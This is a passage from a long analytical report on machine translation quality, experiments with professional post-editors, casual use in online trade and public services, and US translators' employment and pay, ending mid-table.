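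Counting errors may also undervalue good writing. Fiction got the highest scores of any text type in 2025, and Kocmi and colleagues suspect that a translation can be free of errors and still lose the author's voice. The researcher who reassessed the Serbian documents therefore marked exceptionally idiomatic passages as well as errors. These passages made up about 4 percent of the words in the human translation, 3.5 percent in Gemini's and 1 percent or less in several other systems'. The most idiomatic translation, at nearly 6 percent, came from a mid-ranked system that also made many grammatical mistakes. Human translators have an advantage in style over most software, but only a small one over the best systems.

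Commercial data from localisation, the adaptation of products for a foreign market, are more favourable to human translators. *LocQE* (2026) asked annotators to compare machine translations with the final versions after human post-editing. The annotators preferred the human version 61 percent of the time and the machine's 14 percent. By their judgement, clients who pay for post-editing get a better text in most cases, but in more than a third the changes brought no improvement.

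### Legal, medical and specialised text

For high-stakes work, the average score matters less than how often a translation contains a serious error. Judges in the 2026 contest marked an average of 0.30 major errors per passage in human translations written from scratch. Tests on specialist documents are more useful for this purpose, because even a minor error in a prescription may cause harm, whereas a major error in a news story is usually harmless.

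The special test sets in the 2025 contest showed that leading systems still had trouble with specialised terms in some language pairs, but systems are getting much better at using the right term when someone supplies it. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues tested whether systems follow a glossary, a list of required translations such as a law firm or drug company might keep. Cohere's 2025 translation model scored 57 out of 100, and its successor a year later scored 90. Several general-purpose language models also scored about 90, while the translation services DeepL and Google Translate scored 48 and 38. Cohere was testing its own product, though some competitors' models did better.

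Software can now fairly easily keep terms consistent through a 200-page contract, which is a tedious part of a specialist translator's job. Somebody still has to write the glossary, which means deciding, for instance, which Spanish term fits an American trust.

*SwiLTra-Bench* (2025), by Niklaus and colleagues, is a test built from more than 180,000 pairs of translated Swiss laws, summaries of court decisions and press releases. The best general-purpose language models did well on every type of document, while specialised translation systems were strong on laws and weaker on the court summaries. The test used the official human translations as its standard, so it can rank the systems but cannot show whether any of them beat a legal translator.

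Medical researchers have measured harm more directly. In 2019, Khoong and colleagues ran the discharge instructions of 100 emergency patients, 647 sentences, through Google Translate. The software translated 92 percent of the sentences accurately into Spanish and 81 percent into Chinese. The researchers judged that 2 percent of the Spanish sentences and 8 percent of the Chinese ones, about 50 sentences, could cause significant harm.

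Two years later, Taira and colleagues tested 20 common discharge phrases in seven languages. Google Translate kept the meaning in 94 percent of Spanish translations but only 55 percent of Armenian ones. In one Armenian translation, advice to take ibuprofen for pain became advice to take an anti-tank missile.

Software has improved a great deal since then, so these rates don't describe current systems, but quality still varies between languages. Brewster and colleagues (2024) compared ChatGPT, Google Translate and professional translators on 20 sets of discharge instructions for children. The machines were about as good as the professionals in Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese, and clearly worse in Haitian Creole. The 2025 contest showed the same pattern, with machines far behind people in Icelandic and ahead of them in Russian and German. A hospital could therefore find that a human check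 adds little for patients who speak Spanish but is essential for those who speak Haitian Creole. Translators are also hardest to find for patients who speak smaller languages.

The Open Knowledge Association, a Swiss non-profit that has translated over 10,000 Wikipedia articles with AI, examined 119 of them in ten language pairs. Colliander (2026) reports in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (roughly, "AI translates a trillion words a month") that the association's translators changed 27 percent of the AI's text before publication. Three-quarters of the corrections concerned mistakes the AI had introduced, and 5 to 6 percent of the errors changed the meaning. The work took 1,068 hours, or about nine hours per article.

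The association's founder, John Zimmerman, concluded that such texts are not fit to publish unchecked, though he often recommends raw machine translation for internal documents and product lists. Checking did not catch every error. Last spring, Wikipedia's editors restricted several of the association's paid translators after finding invented content, including false source references, in their articles. Zimmerman puts the share of articles flagged at far below 1 percent.

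### How fluent text hides errors

Errors of this kind do the most damage when nobody notices them. A patient who reads about an anti-tank missile will probably ask someone about it. According to Colliander, the medical translator Carol Bereuter told the BBC about an AI translation that turned μ, the symbol for micro, into "milli". This made the dose a thousand times too high in a sentence that otherwise read well. Bereuter thinks better AI has made the problem worse.

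Ariella Baltié, a legal translator, told the BBC about two serious errors near the start of one AI translation. The AI translated the French *le demandeur*, the claimant in a lawsuit, as "the requester", and turned a phrase identifying a woman as Mr Y's wife into a statement that she was marrying him. A reader who had only the translation would miss both errors, because nothing in the sentences looks wrong. However, Baltié earns her living from specialist translation, and her examples don't show how often such errors occur.

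Automatic checks can fail in the same way. Kanojia and colleagues had seven models translate 3,277 documents and used scoring software to choose the best version of each. For about 145 documents, the software chose a version in the wrong language. Of 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian, because the software scored fluent Russian higher than weaker Kazakh. A program that identifies languages solved this problem, but it would not have helped with "milli".

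Wrong names are even harder for software to catch. Many scoring programs compare a machine's translation with a human one, so Kim and colleagues planted errors in the human translations to see how the scores changed. In one test they replaced names with others of the same kind, such as one painter with another. The machine translation's score should fall when the human translation has the wrong name, but it rose in 23 and 27 percent of cases with the two most reliable programs, and in 98 percent with an older one.

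Paid human evaluators also miss errors. The researcher who reassessed the Serbian documents found that the official judges had left some non-existent words unmarked and had marked correct passages as wrong. Post-editors may also miss errors in a fluent machine draft. In Kanojia and colleagues' figures for 2026, post-edited translations contained fewer errors per passage than those written from scratch (0.81 against 1.22), but slightly more major ones (0.36 against 0.30). The two groups did not translate exactly the same texts, so the difference in major errors could be chance. If it is real, post-editors fix the minor errors in a machine's draft but miss some of the major ones.

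## Experiments on translators who work from machine drafts

Agencies sell post-editing on the assumption that correcting a machine's draft is faster than translating from scratch and produces equally good work. Researchers test this by having professionals translate similar texts both ways, then comparing speed and quality.

### Trials before language models

The older statistical systems saved time in some languages but not others. In *Perception vs. reality*, 20 experienced media professionals translated between English and German and between English and Dutch. Post-editing was faster from Dutch to English, marginally faster from English to German, and no faster in the other two directions. The participants felt it was slower in every language pair.

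Neural systems produced better drafts, but the gains in speed remained uneven. *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?* (Terribile, 2023) summarises several trials. Translators of a novel produced 503 words an hour from scratch and 685 from a neural draft. On banking and finance texts, those working from German into French sped up from 585 words an hour to 934, while those working into Italian sped up only from 453 to 495. Better drafts do not reliably lead to faster work. According to Slator's *Machine Translation Quality and Post Editing Speed Research*, a 2021 study by the software company Memsource and Charles University in Prague found a much more complicated relationship between draft quality and speed.

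### Merali's experiment with language models

Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, ran a randomised experiment with 300 professional translators hired through the websites Freelancer and Fiverr. Equal numbers translated from English into Spanish, Hindi and Arabic. All had at least a year's experience, and over 70 percent had three years or more.

Each participant first translated a paragraph without any software. Merali then randomly assigned each of them one of 13 language models or no AI, and gave them five more paragraphs of around 100 words each to translate. These included research summaries, a parliamentary question about the harvest and a passage of fiction. Three experienced translators graded the work on a seven-point scale. Participants earned $10 for the session and $2 more for each translation that scored at least 6.

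Translators without AI averaged 601 seconds per text, and those with a model averaged 414, a saving of 31 percent. The average grade was 4.51 without AI and 4.71 with it. That difference could be chance, although it becomes statistically significant after adjusting for the language and the text. Either way, the translators did not save time by doing worse work. The size of the saving is less certain, because only about 108 of the 1,500 translations, by roughly 22 translators, were done without AI. Merali's standard error is consistent with a saving of 14 to 48 percent.

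The comparison between stronger and weaker models uses far more of the data. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model cut translators' time by 12.3 percent and raised their grades by a quarter of a point. The largest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, so translators using current models may well save more time. In a follow-up also called *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) found a similar trend among more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, whose task times fell by 8 percent with each year of model progress.

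Merali also looked at whether less skilled translators gained more, which would be a sign of deskilling. She classed the half who finished the first paragraph fastest as high-skilled. A tenfold increase in computing power cut this group's time by 4.9 percent and the slower half's by 21.1 percent.

These percentages exaggerate the gap because Merali divided both groups' time savings by the same average, about 427 seconds. The regression results imply that, with AI, the faster half took about 230 seconds per text and the slower half about 600. Relative to their own times, the faster half saved about 10 percent and the slower half about 15 percent, and the data are too noisy to establish that these differ. Speed is also a doubtful measure of skill, since some translators are slow because they are careful. Merali does not compare the two groups' grades, so we cannot tell whether the slower half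 caught up in quality.

A small 2017 trial by Temizöz, described by Terribile, suggests that machine drafts could also widen the competition by letting an agency give a draft to a bilingual engineer instead of a translator. Twenty people worked on a technical text translated from English into Turkish. Subject experts who were not professional translators post-edited 546 words an hour, slightly more than the professionals' 498. The professionals were much faster at revising someone else's post-editing, at 1,752 words an hour against 1,116. These speeds do not show whose version was better.

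### Speed in commercial work

Laboratory experiments use short texts, and participants know they are being timed. Terribile instead analysed the records of a translation company, TranslateMedia, from January 2019 to mid-2021. The records cover the work of 879 translators and revisers in 11 language pairs. It includes 66 million words translated from scratch and 24 million post-edited, mostly in marketing texts.

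Post-editing was 66 percent faster on average. It was 130 percent faster from English to French but 7 percent slower from English to Swedish. A few extreme records can also change the result. The English to Polish averages suggest that post-editing saved 18 percent of translators' time, but without the most extreme 11 percent of jobs, it took 4 percent longer.

The company's managers and clients chose which jobs were suitable for post-editing, rather than assigning them at random. These jobs tended to be well-structured, repetitive texts that would probably have been quicker to translate from scratch too. The software also ignored any pause of more than two minutes, including time spent looking up a term. The true gain from a machine draft could therefore be smaller than 66 percent.

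Even so, if post-editing pays 60 percent of the full rate, the gain is almost exactly what a translator needs to break even. The table applies this assumed rate to each result.

| Work | Change in speed | Change in hourly earnings at 60% of the full rate |
|---|---|---|
| Finance texts, German to Italian | +9% | −34% |
| Novel | +36% | −18% |
| Merali's experiment | +45% | −13% |
| Finance texts, German to French | +60% | −4% |
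| TranslateMedia, all languages | +66% | 0% |
| TranslateMedia, English to French | +130% | +38% |
| TranslateMedia, English to Swedish | −7% | −44% |

(Merali's translators took 31 percent less time, which is the same as working 45 percent faster.)

A single discount for all post-editing would therefore raise some translators' hourly earnings and cut others' nearly in half. Some agencies try to avoid this by paying by edit distance, a measure of how many characters the post-editor changed. Terribile found that edit distance did not correlate strongly with speed. Changing "milli" to "micro" in a drug dose takes a few keystrokes, but the translator may have to check the whole paragraph to find the mistake.

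### Whether post-editing improves the text

Google researchers tested 11 ways of producing a translation, in which people and machines wrote or revised drafts (Liu, Riley and colleagues, *Beyond Human-Only*, 2024). Expert raters scored the results with the MQM method. The table shows the average points deducted per passage translated from English to German, so lower numbers are better.

| First draft | Unrevised | Revised by a person | Revised by a language model |
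|---|---|---|---|
| Professional translator | 3.79 | 3.53 | 2.76 |
| Best machine system (GPT-4) | 3.30 | 2.98 | 3.36 |
| Mid-ranked machine system | 6.45 | 3.83 | 4.02 |

Post-editing brought the mid-ranked system's drafts up to about the level of the professional's own translation, but it improved GPT-4's drafts much less. Human editors cut major errors by 41 percent in the mid-ranked system's drafts and by only 4 percent in GPT-4's. They did make many small corrections to GPT-4's text, and the share of passages with no errors rose from 33.5 to 45.7 percent. A marketing client might pay for that improvement. In a contract or a consent form, major errors matter most, and the editors barely reduced those in GPT-4's drafts.

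People were also poor at checking other people's work. Editors changed 35 percent of the passages in the professional translation but 68 percent of those in GPT-4's, although the raters thought GPT-4's was better. Liu and colleagues suggest that editors overlook errors in text written the way they would write it themselves. A language model that revised the same professional translation removed 28 percent of its major errors, and the result scored highest in the test. Translators may therefore gain more from having a machine check their work than from checking machine translations.

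These results come from one set of translators, and translators vary. Another professional translation of the same passages lost only 2.80 points. For Chinese to English, the same source's professional translation was the worst of all 11 versions. The researchers did not measure the cost of post-editing GPT-4's drafts, but assumed from an industry rule of thumb that it is 60 percent of the cost of translating from scratch.

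### What checking demands and how often it fails

A post-editor has to read the source and the draft, compare them sentence by sentence and decide whether each difference matters. Terribile calculates that even a very fast reader who went through both texts once, without changing anything, could cover at most 9,900 words an hour. Post-editors typically worked at between 530 and 1,440 words an hour, so they spent most of their time on work other than reading.

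Someone translating from scratch has to work out what each sentence means before writing anything, but a post-editor starts with an interpretation on the screen and can accept it without noticing that another was possible. The finished texts in Liu and colleagues' study stayed recognisably close to their first drafts, although this alone does not show that the editors missed anything. People who see one acceptable AI suggestion after another may also begin to confirm them without checking, according to *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024).

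In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) planted 13 critical errors in machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts to measure how many errors professionals miss. They removed a "not", swapped numbers, reversed the meaning of a verb and altered acronyms. Twenty-four professionals then post-edited the Italian or Dutch translations, with three per language in each of four conditions.

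The six post-editors who worked without help corrected 44 percent of the planted errors. Only three of them restored the missing "not", one corrected the swapped numbers, and none corrected the three wrong acronyms in two of the passages.

The other groups saw highlights on words that might be wrong, and they corrected 60 to 63 percent of the errors. One kind of software highlighted all 13 errors, yet its users still left 40 percent of them in place. Several translators said the highlights were distracting and often marked correct text. Most said the highlights had not helped them find errors, although the results show that they had. On medical texts, two-thirds of the translators who had worked with highlights were slower with them, and some took twice as long.

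The trial was small, its interface had no glossary or spellchecker, and planted errors may be harder or easier to spot than real ones. But a catch rate of 44 percent is low for work that clients buy to prevent harm. In the earlier example, one document in ten contains a serious error and a check costs $100. If the check catches 80 percent of those errors, it is worth buying when an error would cause a loss of at least $1,250. At 44 percent, the minimum loss rises to about $2,270.

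Adding a reviser may not solve this problem. TranslateMedia had another linguist revise every translation, and these revisers worked 38 percent faster on post-edited texts than on texts translated from scratch. Terribile suggests that the post-edited texts may have been better, or that the revisers may have regarded post-editing as inferior work and taken less care.

### The audit of Wikipedia articles

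*Ten thousand translated articles* (2026), a post by the Open Knowledge Association's founder on Wikimedia's blog Diff, reports the association's audit of longer translation jobs, covering 119 Wikipedia articles and 1,068 hours of work. The translators changed 27 percent of the AI's text. About a quarter of their corrections fixed weaknesses in the original article, such as unclear wording.

The audit compared each AI draft with the published article, so it counted the errors that translators corrected and treated any they missed as correct text. If the translators caught only 44 percent of the serious errors, as the unaided editors in Sarti and colleagues' study did, the published articles would still contain more serious errors than the translators had removed. The audit cannot show whether they did better.

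404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes some errors that got through. The founder acknowledges that some translators "clearly hadn't read their own output". In the worst case, a translator added material that was not in the original and cited a page on an unrelated subject. The founder considers this a bad editorial decision that the AI draft made easier to overlook.

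The association pays by the hour and sets no quotas, so its translators had little financial reason to rush, but some still failed to read their work. The association now tells them to check that the cited source supports a sentence before translating it. It also looks more closely at anyone who produces an unusually large amount.

### Whether checking erodes skill

*From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026), written for a June 2026 workshop, argues that the change from making to checking damages freelancers' skills. In its account, clients use AI for routine work, then hire freelancers to correct the results for less than they once paid for original work. Freelancers learn mostly through paid jobs, so time spent on repairs replaces practice. As the models improve, clients need fewer repairs, and freelancers lose that work too, having neither kept their old skill nor built a new one.

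Little of this is evidence about skill. Rajpal's own data come from interviews with freelancers, for a still unpublished study, about what clients ask for and pay. The paper also cites research showing that freelancers in occupations exposed to AI lost contracts and income, and that people pay less for AI-assisted work even when its quality is the same. These studies support the claim that the market undervalues checking. None of the evidence in the paper compares what translators could do before and after several years of post-editing. Rajpal calls translation "a completed precedent", but the sources cited there show that post-editing spread and that it pays less than translating from scratch. They don't show that translators became less able.

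The argument also depends on two views of checking that are hard to reconcile. Rajpal says that catching a mistake in fluent text takes skill, which the planted-error trial supports, but later calls the same work "low-skill repair". If checking is difficult, people who do it all day should keep some of their judgement, and may improve it, though they could still lose the ability to write a good translation from scratch. The founder of the Open Knowledge Association reports that several of its translators moved on to better-paid jobs after gaining experience there, but he has an interest in saying so and gives no numbers.

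An experiment could settle much of this by randomly assigning beginners to a year of post-editing or a year of translating from scratch, then testing both groups on translating and on finding planted errors. Merali's participants worked for about an hour each, which is too short to gain or lose a skill.

### Prices, demand and who stays

Merali found that each tenfold increase in computing power raised translators' earnings per minute by 16 percent, because they finished each paragraph faster for the same fee. Clients who know that a job now takes two-thirds of the time will ask for a lower price, and how much of the saving translators keep depends on their bargaining power.

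Experimenters also decide how much text there is, so they can measure how quickly a translator finishes five paragraphs but not whether a client who pays less per page would order more. A 31 percent saving in time could therefore lead to more work for translators, or to fewer translators doing the same amount of work.

Merali recruited only people who had done paid translation in the past year and were comfortable with their AI use being monitored. This excluded anyone who had already left translation because the pay was too low or who refused to work with AI. TranslateMedia's records have the same gap, since they show how fast its translators worked but not what happened to those who stopped.

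## What casual users gained: usage and trade data

The claim that machine translation widened access is the easiest part of the account to believe, because free software can translate text that nobody would pay a translator to handle. Google's own count is the broadest evidence for it. Yao, a Google vice-president, wrote in April 2026 that people translate around a trillion words a month through Google Translate, Google Search, Lens (a camera tool) and Circle to Search (a phone feature for looking up anything circled on the screen). Google Translate covers almost 250 languages.

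The total comes to around 1,000 words, or about two printed pages, for each of the billion or so people who use these tools every month. Much of it is small talk or study. The phrase people translated most often that month was "Thank you", and "I love you" was also among the top queries. About a third of people who use Translate on their phones do so to learn or practise a language.

Professional translators could not produce nearly this much. A translator who writes 500 words an hour, about the speed Terribile gives for a novel, and works 150 hours a month finishes 75,000 words. Translating a trillion words in a month would take about 13 million such translators, many times more than exist. Without machine translation, most of this text would have stayed in its original language.

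But the count gives a translated menu the same weight as a translated diagnosis. It does not show whether a translation was correct, whether it helped the reader, or what the reader would have done without it. Trade data come closer to measuring a benefit because they record what people bought and sold.

### The eBay study

In 2014, eBay replaced Microsoft's Bing Translator with its own software for shoppers in Spanish-speaking Latin America. The site's menus were already in Spanish. From May, the new software translated shoppers' searches into English, and from July it translated the titles of matching items into Spanish. Bing had translated the search *ropa femenina* as "clothes female", while eBay's software translated it as "women's clothing".

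*Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu, 2018) treats the switch as a natural experiment, because some countries got the new software on a known date and others did not. It uses difference-in-differences, comparing the change in eBay's US exports to the Spanish-speaking countries with the change in its US exports to countries that did not get the software. Exports to the two groups had moved together for a year before the switch. Over the next six months, the number of items sold to the Spanish-speaking countries rose by 17.5 percent relative to the others.

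The value of those sales rose less, by 13.1 percent, because average prices fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest that prices fell because American sellers faced more competition from each other.

This comparison would exaggerate the effect if sellers had sent Mexican buyers goods that would otherwise have gone to China. So the study also compared eBay's sales with all US exports to the same Latin American countries, and found an 11.8 percent gain in value. Advertising could also explain the gain, but new buyers did not sign up any faster in Latin America than elsewhere. The software had reached Russia earlier in 2014, but Russia's annexation of Crimea and the sanctions that followed made that launch a poor test.

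The published version of *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (2019) lowered the main estimate to 10.9 percent. In MIT News' *When machine learning packs an economic punch*, Brynjolfsson compared an effect of that size to making the world 26 percent smaller, because distance also holds back trade.

The 2018 version gives the most detail on who gained. These are its estimates of the rise in items sold over six months.

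| | Larger gain | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|
| Type of product | Varied goods, such as clothes and antiques: 18.7% | Standard goods, such as phones and books: 12.5% |
| Price | Under $10: 19.3% | $200 or more: 13.4% |
| Buyer's spending on eBay in the previous year | Under $2,500: 17.6% | $2,500 or more: 11.5% |

The gain also grew with the length of the item's title, by about 1.3 percentage points for each extra word. A shopper can identify a phone by its model number in any language, but needs the words to know what an antique or a coat is like. Buyers gained more on cheap items because working out a foreign title takes the same effort for an $8 item as for an $800 one, and is rarely worth it for the cheap item. Hiring a translator would not have made sense at either price, and no translator could have answered a search within milliseconds.

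These figures measure the effect of better translation, since the shoppers already had Bing. Three linguists judged translations of the 500 most common searches, and the share they accepted rose from 84.4 to 91.4 percent. Introducing translation on a site that had none might have a larger effect. But some shoppers probably bought from the United States what they would otherwise have bought at home, so the gain to American sellers overstates the gain to the buyers. eBay also hired language experts to correct some of the software's output, so the project created a little post-editing work.

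### Later trials and a study of financial analysts

Recent experiments in online shops have found smaller gains. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports trials at a large cross-border shopping platform in 2023 and 2024. In one, the platform randomly assigned 1.85 million shoppers who searched in Arabic, Japanese or Polish to either its existing word-for-word translation of their searches or a generative AI system that tried to work out what they were looking for. Over nine days, sales were 2.9 percent higher in the AI group, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 6 percent. More people bought something, and buyers spent about the same amount each. Across the platform's trials, newer and less active customers tended to gain more, as on eBay.

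*Contrastive Token Learning with Similarity Decay for Repetition Suppression in Machine Translation* (2024) reports a similar gain on Alibaba.com, where a model that translated product titles better raised the value of sales on the Arabic site by 2.96 percent. Companies had a stake in both results. One of Fang's co-authors worked for the platform in Fang's study, and Fang and another co-author were its consultants. Even so, random assignment makes these trials better evidence of cause than the eBay study, and their smaller gains are a reason not to apply the eBay figure to online trade in general.

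Machine translation has also helped financial analysts. In *Breaking the Language Barriers?*, Fang and Lin (2023) studied American analysts who forecast the profits of multinational companies. Google Translate added languages in stages, from nine in 2006 to 108 by 2020, so Fang and Lin could compare a company before and after Google covered the languages of the countries where it operated, and with companies that had few subsidiaries in such countries. Analysts' average forecasts became more accurate by 6.5 percent of a standard deviation, a small but measurable improvement. Analysts also asked more questions about those countries when companies presented their results.

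The gain was larger for analysts who probably did not know the language, and for those whose employers had no one covering companies in the countries concerned. Fang and Lin inferred language skills from analysts' ethnicity, which is a crude measure. The analysts who gained most were those who would otherwise have skipped the foreign source, as we would expect of gist use if the access claim is right. A 2025 version of *Breaking the language barriers?* found similar results for analysts around the world who cover foreign companies.

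### New demand and replaced demand

A free translation takes work from a translator only if the user would otherwise have hired one. Most eBay shoppers would have scrolled past the item, a tourist would have pointed at the menu, and many people would have asked a bilingual friend.

Companies that publish raw output are harder to classify. In 2022, Airbnb began to show guests machine translations of its reviews, which then numbered more than 550 million, according to Airbnb's *Translation Engine launches Reviews after expanding to Messages this summer*. No company would have paid people to translate them. But Airbnb also machine-translates property descriptions. A letting agency with 300 flats might have hired a translator for these, though someone letting a spare room never would have. The head of Translated, which supplies the technology, told Slator that other companies had typically tried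 machine translation only on reviews and similar small subsets. CSA Research notes that Expedia, TripAdvisor and Booking.com have also machine-translated huge amounts of user content for years.

Sometimes the same software improves access and reduces the need for workers. The platform that Fang and colleagues studied employs customer service agents in the Philippines who answer in English, because native speakers in each market would cost about three times as much. By the company's own calculation, satisfaction among customers who did not speak English rose by 5.2 percent when these agents got live translation. The tool also gave the company even less reason to hire people who spoke those customers' languages. VoxEU reports that better machine translation has reduced US employers' demand for foreign language skills in general. Some of the people who lose work to translation apps may therefore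 be receptionists and call-centre staff rather than translators.

Even if only a tiny share of use replaces paid work, it could matter a great deal to translators. If 1 percent of the trillion words Google translates each month would otherwise have gone to professionals, that would be the work of more than 130,000 people. The 1 percent is hypothetical, and nobody knows the true figure, but the example shows how the access claim can be right about 99 percent of use while translators lose a large part of their market. Google's total also leaves out what companies translate with other software, where replacement is most likely.

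### Casual use where mistakes are dangerous

Casual users also turn to free tools in hospitals and police stations. Vieira (2024), in *Uses of AI Translation in UK Public Service Contexts*, surveyed 2,520 people who work in British health care, social care, law, policing and the emergency services. A third had used machine translation at work without anyone editing the output, most often in face-to-face conversation. Google Translate was by far the most common tool. Users were highly satisfied with the software and confident in using it. Vieira's *Critical Language Barriers*, which presents the same survey, adds that 58 percent of these users used their own devices and 72 percent had no training in machine translation.

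The true share could be higher or lower. Initially 998 people, or 40 percent, said they had used machine translation at work, but Vieira counted only the 829 who completed a second questionnaire and passed its checks. Others remembered only later that they had used it. But all the respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, so they may use online tools more than their colleagues do. More than 80 percent worked in health or social care, so the survey provides little evidence about the police.

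In the book *Translate* (Cambridge University Press), Vieira (2026) classifies such uses by how much people rely on the software to understand each other and how much is at stake.

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| **High reliance** | Telling a relative who speaks no English when visiting hours are | Taking a medical history in an emergency department |
| **Low reliance** | Giving directions with the help of gestures | Having a bilingual colleague check the translation |

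Vieira welcomes most of the uses on the left. They rarely compete with interpreters, since people don't book one for something as simple as telling a patient the time, and without the software these conversations would have gone worse or not happened. The danger is mostly in the top right, where people depend on the software for something important.

That cell mixes two situations with different remedies. Sometimes no interpreter can come in time. One supervisor of emergency call handlers described using machine translation to tell callers that staff were trying to connect an interpreter. Leaving those callers in silence would have been more dangerous. But the book also describes staff using machine translation for consent forms and leaflets, which rarely change, are seldom urgent and are read by many patients. A signed form may also matter later in court. A professional translation that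 costs $200 and serves 1,000 patients costs 20 cents per patient. Using the software for these texts takes work from a translator, saves almost nothing and adds a risk for the patient.

Conversations can also move from one cell to another, as when a relative asks about visiting hours and then about treatment. Vieira gives the example of a parent who feels able to question a paediatrician only after the telephone interpreter, booked weeks before, has hung up. The doctor must then either continue with translation software or break off a conversation that may not happen again.

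Social workers and others told Vieira about professional interpreters who did not turn up or who mistranslated. Some social workers used an app to check an interpreter they did not trust. Vieira considers this risky because a qualified interpreter is still likely to be more reliable than the app.

People in custody or detention have the least chance to object to a bad translation. Vieira's *AI Translation in Critical Services* quotes a 2019 British survey in which a mental health advocate described using machine translation to explain their rights to people detained under the Mental Health Act. An interpreter later told the advocate that one of these texts was "almost unintelligible". Today's software would probably do better, but the advocate could not have spotted the problem alone. Asylum seekers face a similar risk with their written statements, which have legal weight. An applicant who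 cannot read the English version will not notice a wrong date that makes the story look inconsistent.

Speakers of languages with little written data are worst off, because they have both weak software and few translators. Vieira attributes the shortage of translators partly to a lack of training courses. Commercial pressure does little to help, because companies improve translation for the languages their customers speak. The platform in Fang and colleagues' search trial chose Arabic, Japanese and Polish because its older software had worked badly for them, but each has tens of millions of speakers. Google lists almost 250 languages, but its translations for some may be too poor to rely on in a clinic.

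Vieira worries that managers will use any defence of machine translation to justify cutting language budgets. Such cuts cannot come from the harmless uses on the left of the grid, because most of those never involved an interpreter. A hospital that saves a lot of money with a translation app is probably saving it on conversations and documents where a mistake could hurt someone.

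## What happened to translators' jobs and earnings

The upmarket claim, unlike the access claim, is about professional translators, so if it is true, data on their jobs and pay should reflect it. The best evidence for it would be growth in legal, medical and other high-stakes translation, or rising pay for the people who do it.

### The official count in the United States

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes two counts of translators and interpreters, which it treats as one occupation. One count includes self-employed people, while the other comes from a survey of employers and leaves them out.

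| Year | All jobs | Employees only | Median pay of employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | | 18,600 | $32,590 |
| 2010 | 58,400 | | |
| 2011 | | 47,950 | $44,160 |
| 2016 | 68,200 | | $46,120 |
| 2020 | | 56,920 | $52,330 |
| 2021 | 69,400 | 52,170 | $49,110 |
| 2023 | 78,300 | 51,560 | $57,090 |
| 2025 | 73,900 | 52,060 | $60,170 |

The pay figures are not adjusted for inflation. The 2002 figures for employees come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*. Later ones come from the survey's 2011, 2020, 2021 and 2023 editions and from WageDex, a website that compiles the Bureau's data. Lee cited the 19 percent rise in the count of all jobs from 2010 to 2021 to argue that machine translation had not put many translators out of work.

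By 2011, the number of employees had risen to more than two and a half times its 2002 level, although free web translation already existed. Over the next 14 years it grew by less than 9 percent. The Financial Times dates the slowdown to around 2010, when Google Translate took off, and calculates that the occupation's share of all US employment is now almost 20 percent below its peak.

The newspaper links the recent part of this decline to newer AI translation, but almost all of the fall in the number of employees came between May 2020 and May 2021, before ChatGPT existed and while the pandemic was keeping interpreters away from meetings. Some of the fall may be sampling error, since the 2020 estimate could easily be off by 2,400. Since 2021 the number has barely moved, but the share has kept falling because other employment has grown.

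Self-employed people account for nearly all of the jobs lost since 2023, but the estimates are too erratic to establish a trend. Slator reported that they held 32 percent of the 78,300 jobs in 2023, or about 25,000. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*, they held 28 percent of 73,900 in 2025, or about 20,700. We would expect a fall like this, of a sixth in two years, if language models hit freelancers first. But the number of self-employed people had risen steeply just before, since subtracting employees from all jobs gives about 17,000 in 2021.

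Written translation probably lost a larger share of its jobs than the combined count shows. If translators held 40 percent of the jobs in 2023 and the number of interpreters did not fall, the loss of 4,400 jobs would be a 14 percent cut in translators' jobs, compared with 6 percent overall. Schools and hospitals, which need many interpreters, account for 22 percent of the jobs.

The Bureau's job forecasts have also fallen. In October 2017, it forecast 80,300 jobs by 2026, Slator reported. It now expects 75,400 by 2035, growth of 2 percent in ten years, compared with 3 percent for all occupations. It expects much of the new demand to be for interpreting, for example in American Sign Language on video calls. The Bureau also reasons that computers cannot yet match human translators in most cases, but the best systems in the 2025 WMT contest matched them in most language pairs.

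In June 2024, Michigan Public reported that the "great AI massacre of translator jobs" had not arrived, and the official job count supported this. The 2025 count shows no massacre either, but the occupation has stopped growing. The count does not show whether the work has shifted toward higher-end translation.

China's figures are harder to interpret. Peng Tianyang, the dean quoted by 樊, said that about 6.87 million people worked in translation and that their number was growing by 0.9 percent a year. The industry's output shrank in 2025, so more people were sharing less revenue. Peng warned against too much pessimism, since the statistics leave out technology companies that sell AI translation. Those companies' sales may mean that clients are still buying translation, but they are not income for translators. The Chinese count is almost a hundred times the American one, so it must include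 many people for whom translation is only a small part of the job.

### What employees earn

Lee found that median pay fell by 8 percent after inflation between 2010 and 2021, but the size of the fall depends partly on the year he ended with. The median dropped by more than $3,000 between 2020 and 2021, and by 2023 it was above its 2020 level. Lee gives the 2010 median as $60,357 in 2023 dollars, so the 2023 median of $57,090 was about 5 percent lower.

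Pay has still grown more slowly than in other occupations. WageDex calculates that median pay for interpreters and translators rose by 16.1 percent between May 2019 and May 2025, while the typical occupation's median rose by 24.5 percent. Consumer prices rose by about a quarter over those six years. The median interpreter or translator on a payroll earned 25 percent more than the median American employee in 2016 and 18 percent more in 2025.

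The Financial Times, however, found that translators' typical wages are now below the whole-economy average for the first time. Both findings can be true, because a few very high salaries pull the average for all workers far above the median. Data USA's *Interpreters and translators*, which uses census data, shows a much wider gap, with average pay of $47,046 in 2024 against $69,878 for all workers. Part-time work probably explains much of the difference from the Bureau's figures, because the Bureau calculates yearly pay by multiplying hourly pay by 2,080 hours, the equivalent of 40 hours a week all year. Someone who earns the median rate of $28.93 for 20 hours a week counts as earning $60,170, but receives about $30,000.

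Changes across the whole pay scale are more informative than the change in the median. This table compares the Bureau's 2011 figures with those for 2025, listed in O*NET's *National Wages 27-3091.00*.

| Position on the pay scale | 2011 | 2025 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent earn less than | $23,710 | $37,070 | 56% |
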